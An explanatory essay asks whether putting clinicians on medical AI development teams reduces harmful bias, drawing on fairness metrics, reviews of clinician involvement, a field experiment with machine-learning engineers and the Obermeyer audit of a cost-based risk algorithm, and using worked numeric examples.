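# Does Embedding Clinicians in Model Development Reduce Harmful Bias in Medical AI?

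## What medical AI bias is and what it means to embed a clinician

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in past data to estimate something about a patient or write about their care. An estimated 65% of US hospitals were using tools based on prediction models in 2023 (cited in Neher and Wolfson, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*). Such tools can work well on average but badly for some patients, for instance by missing disease more often in women than in men. A common proposal for preventing this is to bring doctors and nurses into the teams that build the tools. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) calls clinical feedback "essential to developing fair and well-performing AI models" and recommends that developers actively involve clinicians.

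The claim that embedding clinicians in model development reduces harmful bias is a claim about cause and effect. Testing it requires a clear definition of bias and a clear account of what the clinicians do, because people use both "bias" and "involvement" loosely.

### How developers build a medical model

A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient into a probability. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. To build such a model, developers collect the records of past patients. From each record they take inputs, such as age, blood results or scan measurements, and a label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce (here, whether the tumour proved malignant). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for these models, calls the inputs predictors and the label the outcome.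 Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its probabilities fit the labels. The developers then check the model on patients whose records were not used in training.

Developers make many decisions before training a model. In the 13-step guide *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024), Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues start with the model's purpose: which patients it is for, what it should predict, where it will run, who will use it and which decision it will inform. They recommend a team that includes clinicians, statisticians and, ideally, people who have lived with the illness. Training cannot fix a poor answer to these questions. For example, the label may be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If it is a bad proxy, a well-trained model will be good at predicting the proxy, as happened with an American algorithm that predicted cost instead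 of illness.

Before a predicted probability can change a patient's care, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the risk score above which a patient gets a test, a warning flag or a treatment. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is that the surgeon perform the more extensive operation when the risk is above 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this means accepting up to nine such operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with a malignant tumour. In general, a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true case. When clinicians from different countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which means accepting at most 19 false alarms per true case at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest. The choice of threshold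 therefore changes how many women have major surgery, even though the model stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues want the threshold to be chosen for medical rather than statistical reasons, and the guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* also involves patients in the choice through focus groups.

Medical language models, which power chatbots that answer health questions, are built differently. Developers first train a network on vast amounts of unlabelled text, typically to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then adjust it on narrower material, a stage that *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* calls fine-tuning. There is no column of labels to check the finished system's answers against. An open answer can take many forms and still be clinically correct, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response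 Clinical Questions* (2026) points out, and it can mix true statements with false ones. The same question can also produce different answers each time, because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* stresses this difference from older AI tools.

Experts therefore have to influence a language model in other ways. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The experts supplied example conversations, helped draft the scoring criteria and reviewed outputs, while a second language model did part of the scoring. A physician working on a medical chatbot can contribute in much the same ways.

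### When a difference between groups is a harmful bias

The glossary in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical bias as a consistent gap between predicted and observed values, and social bias as the consistent disadvantage of a person or group. Harmful bias in a medical model combines the two. It is a systematic difference in error or benefit that leaves a group of patients worse off. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELD, a score that helps to decide who receives a liver transplant. MELD relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, so a single reference standard makes their kidneys look healthier than they are and lowers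 their chance of a transplant.

A difference between groups is not enough to show such a bias. In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues note that men have a higher risk of non-small-cell lung cancer, so a model that gives men higher scores may be right. They also describe research in Singapore that found worse breast cancer outcomes among Malaysian women and traced the gap to delays in seeking examination and treatment. Forcing a model to predict equal outcomes in that case would hide the problem. In Neher and Wolfson's view, whether unequal accuracy is unfair depends on how the model is used, who the affected patients are and how large the gap is.

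Sensitivity and calibration by group help to find the gaps that matter. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Calibration by group is whether patients with the same risk score have the same actual risk, whichever group they belong to. For example, of every 100 patients with a score of 20%, 20 should have the disease in both group A and group B. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients.

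| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| With the disease and flagged | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Without the disease but flagged | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy (share of correct results) | 94.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 6% | 9.2% |
| Actual rate of disease | 10% | 10% | 10% |

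Developers who reported only the right-hand column would show an accuracy of 93.5% and an average prediction close to the truth, although a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. They would leave out that the model misses 12 of the 20 ill patients in group B, compared with 8 of the 80 in group A. Group B is small, so its errors have little effect on the overall results. Matos and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for good overall performance that masks poor performance in a subgroup.

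Calibration fails in group B as well. Neher and Wolfson write the average gap in a group *z* as δ(*z*) = E[*Y* − *ŝ* | *Z* = *z*], where *Y* is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, and *ŝ* is the predicted risk. For group B, the gap is 10% − 6%, or 4 percentage points. A positive value means the model underestimates risk. Overestimates at low scores can cancel underestimates at high ones, so a gap of zero would not prove good calibration. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore compares groups score by score. It also gives the usual reason for caring about calibration, which is that if the same score means different true risks in two groups, decisions based on it are less justified for one of them.

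When a disease is more common in one group, a model with perfect calibration in each group will usually still have unequal sensitivity at a single threshold. Equal performance is also not always the right target. A developer could close the gap in the table by degrading the model until it caught only 40% of cases in group A too, which would help no patient. Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group. Evidence that clinician involvement helps should therefore show fewer errors among the patients for whom the model performed worse, not just a narrower gap. This is hard to establish in small groups. If a model finds 8 of 20 cases in group B, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

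Another common way to test language models is to hold the clinical facts constant and change only the description of the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social details. If the recommended care changes with those details for no medical reason, the model is at fault. Clinicians can help write such tests. Three licensed clinicians wrote 111 of the 415 items in the bias test set in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*.

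### Degrees of involvement

An embedded clinician is a doctor, nurse or other health professional who takes part in building a model. Their involvement can range from an hour's interview to years of leading the project.

Consultation is the lightest form of involvement. Developers interview clinicians or watch them try a prototype, then make the decisions alone. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a preliminary stage that may not count as participation. Annotation means labelling cases by human judgment, such as marking which scans show a tumour. It is hard to rank by influence because annotators may have no say in a project's aims, yet the model learns to reproduce their judgments. In co-design, clinicians and developers work out the design together, often in workshops and over several prototypes. Participatory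 design, which grew out of democratic traditions in workplace technology, also gives future users a share in decisions about goals.

Clinical leadership puts a clinician in charge of the project's purpose. The clinician does not have to make every technical decision, as *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) observes in a study of AI agents that program for clinicians. *Critical conversations* reports a comparable scale from Delgado and colleagues: consult, include, collaborate, own.

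When clinicians join a project matters as much as their rank in it. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* that healthcare projects conventionally involve professionals only after data preparation and modelling. By then developers have usually chosen the model's label and inputs. Rambach and colleagues warn of tokenism, in which clinicians take part formally but have little influence, and of developers who use feedback to justify decisions they have already made.

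Embedding a clinician in development differs from having one check a finished tool's output at the bedside. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent questions the patient and proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan, and a physician reviewer decides whether the patient should see them. Clinicians also helped design the reviewers' workspace, so they were embedded in at least the interface design. The phrase "clinician-in-the-loop" covers both roles, which is unfortunate because a reviewer can protect one patient from a mistake without changing the model. The reviewer's corrections change the model only if developers feed them back into training, which makes the reviewer an annotator.

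### The causal claim and the evidence it needs

The claim that embedded clinicians reduce harmful bias depends on three steps. Their involvement must change a design decision, the new decision must lower error for the group that the model served worse, and the lower error must lead to better care and better health. Any of these steps can fail. For example, clinicians may only confirm what the developers had planned, or staff on a busy ward may not read the improved score. Embedding clinicians can also increase bias if they bring a mistaken belief about some group of patients into the design.

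To show that a clinician's involvement changed a decision, researchers need some record of what the developers would otherwise have done, such as a dated protocol or an earlier version of the model. A remark in the final paper that clinical input was valuable is not enough.

The best evidence on how clinicians' decisions affect subgroup error comes from building a model twice from the same data, with and without the clinicians' contribution, and comparing sensitivity and calibration by group on new patients. Such studies are fairly inexpensive by medical standards. Qin and colleagues used the core of this design for delirium, a state of acute confusion. They built one version with physician-guided inputs and another with automated selection alone, both from the same 3,862 hospital admissions. Their third version lacked both the physicians' guidance and the information from radiology reports,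 so comparing against it cannot isolate what the physicians added. The user study in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* had six clinicians but no conventional development team for comparison.

Even the paired design has limits. It uses only one set of physicians, and another set might have chosen different inputs. Errors in the label also affect the comparison. If the records understate illness in some group, both versions are scored against the same wrong labels, and the more accurate version may score worse.

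Evidence about care and health has to come from patients, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns the two versions. Matos and colleagues point out that existing fairness metrics provide little information about how a model affects patients. Outcomes after launch are also hard to interpret because the model influences them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, doctors treat them all, and the treatment halves the risk. Fifteen complications follow instead of 30, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If doctors treat one group more readily than another, the same effect can create an apparent group bias or hide a real one. Neher and Wolfson propose estimating what would have happened without treatment and checking the predictions against that estimate.

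This is one reason to distrust a before-and-after account of a tool becoming fairer once clinicians joined the project. Another is that the team may well have changed the data, the algorithm and the threshold in the same months. Teams whose tools got no fairer also have less reason to publish. Satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence of fairness, because they don't measure error rates by group or patient outcomes. They may show that clinicians who helped design a tool like and trust it, which may well affect whether anyone uses it.

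## What clinicians are asked to do in AI projects

In most published projects, clinicians explain what they need from a tool and comment on prototypes, while developers design the model. Rambach and colleagues describe this pattern in their October 2026 review of AI-based decision support, software that helps clinical staff make decisions about individual patients. They screened 4,318 records and included 37 papers, excluding papers that had no participatory element or no AI component.

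Only eight of the 37 papers in the review described their approach with terms such as co-design or participatory design. Because so few did, the review also included projects that only consulted clinicians. It therefore mixes clinicians embedded in development with people who only tried a tool and gave an opinion.

### Who takes part and what they influence

Rambach and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians took part in nearly all the studies, but their detailed list has physicians in 27 of the 37, nurses in 16 and therapists in five. Participants usually came from the profession that would use the tool, but a tool for doctors may also depend on what nurses notice and write down. Nurses observe patients continuously and pick up small changes in behaviour, which hospital systems often don't store in a form that a model can use. Rambach and colleagues argue that a team without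 nurses may overlook such omissions. This is plausible, but they have no figures on whether tools built with nurses make fewer errors for any group of patients.

In six studies, clinicians helped identify variables for training the model. The projects included tools for sleep staging, rehabilitation assessment, checking feeding tubes on medical images and detecting a serious eye infection after surgery. The teams used interviews, workplace observation, workshops and prototype tests to learn which information mattered. Of the contributions in the review, this one comes closest to changing what a model learns, and it could affect fairness. For example, a clinician might question the use of creatinine in a score like MELD and suggest another marker. But the review gives no error rates by patient group for the six models, so it can't show whether the clinicians' variables helped the patients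 who were worse served.

In 19 studies, clinicians also commented on data problems such as incomplete records, wrong inputs, inconsistent coding or a lack of diversity among the patients. These comments mostly came up in interviews and prototype tests that had other aims. Developers still made most of the decisions about model and algorithm design themselves, which Rambach and colleagues see as an unequal distribution of power.

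That criticism is stronger for some decisions than for others. A cardiologist has no special insight into whether a neural network will outperform a simpler method. But clinical knowledge is relevant to some decisions that look technical, such as which patients to exclude, what to assume when a test result is missing, and how heavily to penalise a missed case during training. A missing result may mean that a patient was too well to need the test or that nobody offered it, and someone who has worked on the ward is more likely to know which.

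Participants directly raised concerns related to bias in only four of the 37 studies, even with bias defined broadly. The concerns included inconsistent or biased outputs, recommendations too generic for the people using them, and doctors anchoring on the AI's suggestion (sticking too closely to the first answer they see). Anchoring is a bias in the user's reasoning and need not disadvantage any group of patients. The concern closest to harmful bias was that a model might perform unevenly across patient groups or clinical situations.

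The figure of four counts only published accounts, so the true number of projects in which clinicians talked about fairness may be higher. When a paper did not mention a topic, Rambach and colleagues recorded it as "not reported" and did not assume that the discussion never took place. A short paper about a screen design could easily leave out an argument about which patients were missing from the data.

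### Fairness research with few clinicians

Researchers who study fairness in medical AI seldom report working with clinicians. In a 2025 review, Liu and colleagues documented clinician involvement in 33 of 467 studies of clinical AI fairness, or 7%. In 16 of the 33, clinicians evaluated or validated the model's outputs. In 12, they took part in experiments on how a model affects decisions or how people work with it. In the remaining five, they supervised the system and gave feedback that developers used to refine it.

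Liu and colleagues count all of this as "clinician-in-the-loop". The five supervision studies are the clearest cases of embedded clinicians. In one, developers aligned the model's explanations with those of experts. The 16 evaluation studies may include more cases of embedding, if the developers acted on the clinicians' judgments.

According to the two reviews, projects that involve clinicians rarely discuss fairness with them, and few fairness projects document any clinician involvement. Evidence that involvement reduces bias must therefore come from the small number of projects that do both, which weakens the case for embedding clinicians. By Liu and colleagues' count, clinicians' feedback directly refined the system in about 1% of fairness studies.

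### The earlier picture and what has changed

Reviews from the start of the decade describe much the same division of labour. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, examined 24 studies in which designers presented their own working tool. Five teams consulted clinicians throughout the design process, while the other 19 mostly consulted them at later stages. Nine of the 24 reported contact with users before any design work, and 12 reported getting feedback only after they had finished the design. Fifteen of the tools were for physicians and four were for nurses.

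These counts also depend on what teams chose to publish, which led to a public disagreement about another review. Schwartz and colleagues searched the literature on hospital prediction tools up to October 2019 and concluded that clinician involvement was limited. Sendak and colleagues objected that the review defined involvement too narrowly. They argued that clinical leaders often co-author these papers and are also involved through their working relationships with the data scientists, which a search for interviews and workshops will miss.

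Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021), in *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post*, conceded that they should have consistently described clinician involvement as not widely *reported*, rather than not widely practised. But they refused to treat a clinician's name on a paper as proof of clinical input, because a doctor who now spends all their time on research or management can't offer what a practising user of the tool can. In their view, a good team needs people with expert knowledge, people with the authority to decide and people who will use the tool. They gave Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool for sepsis, as an example of a project that had all three.

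Both sides have a point, and their dispute limits what any review of this kind can prove. A team led by a physician may not need a focus group to learn what physicians want, but it may also never consult a nurse.

Since then, the literature has grown and its vocabulary has changed. At least 17 of the 37 studies in the 2026 review date from 2024 or later, as do five of the eight that use terms such as co-design. The division of labour has changed less. Rambach and colleagues note that the earlier review by Schwartz and colleagues also found clinicians mainly selecting variables, annotating data and validating results, while technical developers did almost all the core modelling. The counts can't be used to calculate a trend because the reviews used different inclusion criteria, but both reviews found that clinicians often join after the main decisions have been made.

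### Why timing matters

A clinician can only influence decisions that are still open. The table sets out how the options narrow in a typical prediction project.

| When the clinician joins | What the team can still change | What would require starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Purpose, patients, label, inputs | Nothing yet |
| Before training | Inputs, exclusions and sometimes the label | Which patients and measurements are in the data |
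| At the prototype stage | Decision threshold, display, explanations, warnings | Label, inputs and training data |
| After launch | Staff training, advice on use, monitoring | The model itself |

Suppose a hospital wants to predict an illness that affects 100 of every 1,000 patients in both group A and group B. Doctors test group B less often, so the records show 90 cases per 1,000 in group A and 60 in group B. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will predict an average risk of 9% for group A and 6% for group B, although the true risk is 10% for both.

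A clinician who tests the prototype may ask for a clearer chart or a better explanation of the score. Making both changes would leave the average prediction for group B at 6%. Correcting it requires a better label or better data, such as results from a period when everyone had the test. The clinician may well suspect the problem, but by then the team has spent most of its budget and may have promised the hospital a launch date.

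Changes made after training can sometimes help. Of the 267 studies in Liu and colleagues' review that tried to reduce bias, 31 adjusted the model's outputs at this stage, and 19 of those set different thresholds for different groups. A lower threshold for group B would catch more of its patients. But to choose that threshold well, the team would need to know how many cases the records had missed, which the records don't show.

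Many fairness projects start with most of these choices already made. In 308 of the 467 studies, researchers used only public datasets. A clinician who joins such a project can question the data but can't add patients whom the original hospitals never recorded. If the dataset consists of labelled X-rays, someone outside the project has usually assigned the labels too.

Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, examined 32 guidance frameworks and found none that recommended involving clinicians in data preparation. Yet clinicians know things about records that are hard to learn from the records themselves. For example, they may know that two hospitals use different codes for the same diagnosis, or that staff order a certain test only when they already suspect the disease. They can also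 say whether the patients in a dataset resemble the ones they treat.

Clinicians who join a project early may still have little influence. Tulk Jesso and colleagues observed in their own work that clinicians can be reluctant to speak frankly in large meetings, particularly when supervisors are present. One team in the 2026 review held separate sessions for physicians and nurses for a similar reason. Clinicians may also lack time, since they usually do this work on top of caring for patients. Only five of the 37 studies are listed as offering pay or protected working time.

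The timing argument explains why late feedback is unlikely to fix a biased label, but clinicians who join early might still choose the same label or a worse one.

### Whether clinicians can recognise a biased model

Evaluating outputs is the most common role for clinicians in fairness studies, and it depends on their being able to spot bias. Reading individual cases is a poor way to do that. The invented model in the previous section missed 12 of the 20 ill patients in group B. Those 20 were spread among 1,000 patients, so a clinician who reviews 50 cases chosen at random will see, on average, one of them. That one case gives the clinician almost no evidence of how the model handles the other ill patients in the group.

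With 500 cases, the clinician would see about 10 ill patients from group B, of whom the model had missed six, and about 40 from group A, of whom it had missed four. That gap is large enough to notice, but only if someone tabulates the results by group. A clinician's diagnostic skill does not replace that step, but it is useful afterwards for working out why the model is failing and whether the reason is medical.

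Some researchers have tried to organise that second step. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) proposes that panels of experts from several disciplines examine a model's explanations together. It draws on social epidemiology, the study of how social conditions affect health. The panels would suggest reasons for the associations a model has found, including confounders, which are outside factors that create a misleading link between two things.

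*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes how one such panel worked. Clinical experts first described the anatomy in the images and what the model seemed to have picked up. Social scientists and researchers who study technology in its social setting then did their own reviews, with access to the clinicians' notes. The panel's prompts covered topics such as hospital room layouts and people's experience of using the imaging equipment. Members also searched the literature in their own fields before meeting to seek a consensus.

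The division of work makes sense because a radiologist can recognise a feature in an image without knowing why it is more common among patients from one neighbourhood. However, having clinicians review the features first is risky because their notes may influence everyone who reads them. If the clinicians dismiss a feature as normal anatomy, a later reviewer may not question it.

Both works set out a process for discussing bias rather than a test of how well clinicians detect it. To test detection directly, researchers could give clinicians several models, some with a deliberate fault affecting one group of patients, then count the faults they find and the sound models they wrongly flag. False alarms matter because a team that mistakes a real medical difference for bias and "corrects" it can make its model worse.

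### An experiment on who builds the model

The most direct test of embedding clinicians would randomly assign development teams to work with or without them. Qin and colleagues came close in one respect with their paired delirium models, but they compared two sets of inputs rather than two kinds of team. The nearest known experiment on developers is from outside medicine.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, ran a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were taking an intensive course at a large research university, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics test scores from biographical details of the kind found in job applications, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers measured the errors against the real scores. They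 also altered only the gender in some applications to see whether the prediction changed.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to one of four conditions:

- training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were an unrepresentative sample;
- training data without that flaw;
- the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

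Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives.

Advice had weaker effects. The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic, not by removing the consistent error. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those who received it did not follow it, and this group's algorithms were worse than those from engineers who received only the reminder. This is a concern for projects that embed clinicians as advisers, because their advice won't improve a model if the developers don't use it.

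The researchers also found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias produced less biased algorithms. This part of the study is weaker because the researchers couldn't randomly assign gender or background. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the researchers could have missed a real difference in that group.

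Applying these results to clinicians takes some care, because gender and ethnicity are not professional expertise and predicting test scores does not require knowing how a hospital works. A clinician's most valuable contribution might be to notice that a dataset leaves out the sickest patients and insist on a better one, but the engineers in the experiment had to use the training data they were given. Still, the results support giving clinicians a say over the data, rather than expecting their presence on a team to make the code fairer.

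A mixed team might help because prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, so two men were more likely to make similar mistakes. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved performance, even though neither was less biased alone. If two predictions have the same error variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The variance therefore halves if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and doesn't change if they are identical (ρ = 1).

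A clinician and an engineer may well make different mistakes, and averaging their estimates could reduce the effect of those mistakes, but it won't remove an error they share. If both rely on records that understate a group's risk by four percentage points, their average will also understate it by four points.

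## Choosing the outcome the model predicts

Label choice means deciding which recorded quantity a model will predict. Hospital databases don't record how much help someone will need next year, so developers choose a proxy, such as a bill, a diagnosis code or a return to hospital. If the proxy reflects need differently in two groups of patients, a model can predict the proxy accurately and still misjudge one group's needs.

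The best-known example is the American algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a large racial gap in the algorithm's results and traced it to the use of cost as the label.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Health systems used the algorithm to select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. The algorithm was Impact Pro, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

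The audit covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who looked at further information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

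To test for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration by group. They wrote the condition for an unbiased score as

E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*]

where *R* is the risk score, *W* and *B* stand for White and Black patients, and *Y* is the outcome of interest. In words, White and Black patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. Someone still has to decide what *Y* is, and in this case the verdict depended on it.

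The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But its scores were a poor measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

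Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. These measurements are a useful check on the count of conditions, which depends partly on whether doctors diagnosed them. If Black patients were also less likely to be diagnosed, the true gap in illness was wider than the gap in the count.

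The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower total, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by health workers and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicted these costs correctly would rank Black patients below equally ill White patients.

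### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, but care costs $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,400 in group B. A hospital offers its programme to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, and the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B | Who qualifies |
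|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | $6,000 | $4,200 | Nobody |
| 4 | 15 | $8,000 | $5,600 | Group A only |
| 5 | 15 | $10,000 | $7,000 | Group A only |
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $8,400 | Both groups |

Patients in group A need four conditions to qualify, while patients in group B need six. The programme therefore takes 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. A better algorithm or more training data would not help, because the cost predictions are already perfect.

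If the hospital selected patients by number of conditions instead, it could fill the same 50 places with everyone who has at least five. Each group would get 25 places, and 15 patients in group A with four conditions would lose their places to 15 patients in group B with five. When places are limited, correcting a label takes help away from some people. The argument for correcting it here is that the patients who gain places are sicker than those who lose them.

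Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a similar exchange with the real patients. They took a White patient just above the enrolment threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. Among patients automatically identified for the programme, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the size of the gap, but a new label is unlikely to close all of it. The simulation compared patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, and that information isn't available when a model makes its prediction.

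### What changed when the label changed

The audit team then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. None used race as an input. The team tested them on the one-third of the data it had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

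| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. This suggests the last model was fairer, because the audit had already shown that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, though a higher share is not always fairer.

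The models trained on the new labels also did about as well as the total-cost model by the hospital's own standards. Care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those chosen by the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%). Patients chosen by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more than either group, and that model still selected a larger share of Black patients than the total-cost model. A team that looked only at overall performance would have had little reason to prefer one label to another.

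The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in the dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

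This is strong evidence that a new label can reduce bias, because the two versions differed only in the label. The test slightly overstates the reduction because it measured health, which was also part of the new label. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to use the results in a later version of the product. The 2019 paper has no data on whether patients received better care or became healthier as a result.

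### How far doctors corrected the bias

The hospital's primary care doctors had a say in enrolment alongside the algorithm, so they had a chance to correct its scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this figure with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients are selected | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
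|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment differed from random selection by less than one percentage point, or about 12 of the roughly 1,300 patients enrolled, counting each year separately. Chance could easily account for this difference (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than the randomly selected ones, although choosing by predicted health within the same score bands would have nearly doubled the enrolled group's share of the illness.

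The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. The simulations left out administrative factors that affected enrolment, such as where a patient's practice was and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor may also have known that a very ill patient already had good support at home or did not want more appointments. But if the doctors relied on such knowledge, it did not noticeably change the programme's racial make-up.

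These doctors were in the loop as users of the algorithm, but they had no say in its label. Each saw only their own patients, so they would have had trouble noticing a pattern across 50,000 people. Their record is a reason not to rely on user review to fix a bad label, but it is much weaker evidence of what a doctor could have done on the team that chose the label.

### Would embedded clinicians have chosen a better label?

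The team that found the problem included Obermeyer, an emergency physician, and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist. The other two worked in a hospital department of medicine and a health policy institute. Their success is weak evidence for putting clinicians on development teams, because they were auditing a finished product. They could also see the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and what later happened to the patients, whereas most outside researchers who study commercial algorithms have to guess at some of these.

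Medical knowledge clearly helped, because someone had to decide which illnesses to count, which blood tests indicated their severity and how care management was supposed to benefit patients. The team also needed skill in measurement to set up the calibration test and the simulations, and none of this would have produced a result without the data. A single successful audit cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether a team of economists with the same access would have found the gap on its own.

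Doctors also don't learn the most important fact, the difference in spending on equally ill patients, from treating patients. Health researchers had known about such differences for at least two decades, yet cost remained the standard outcome to predict. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, and clinicians probably worked on at least one of them.

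After the audit, a defender of the product argued that it caused no racial bias when people used it to predict cost, according to Massive Science. Obermeyer agreed that it predicted cost equally well for both groups, but said that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". He blamed a mistake that software developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers all made. If he is right, adding a clinician who made the same mistake would not have helped.

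Cost was also a reasonable choice in some ways, because insurers record it thoroughly, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Ideally, a hospital would predict how much each patient will benefit from joining. Neither cost nor the number of conditions measures that, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a nurse can help most. Clinicians could improve the label, for example by identifying the heart failure patients whose next emergency is preventable. But they cannot determine from their training whether a place should go to the patient who would gain the most health or the one who would save the most money.

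### Progress since the audit

Many of the biased algorithms were still in use more than four years later, according to Obermeyer's 2024 Senate testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. He said that many developers still described cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". He added that the problem extends beyond race, because poorer, rural and less-educated patients also get less care than they need.

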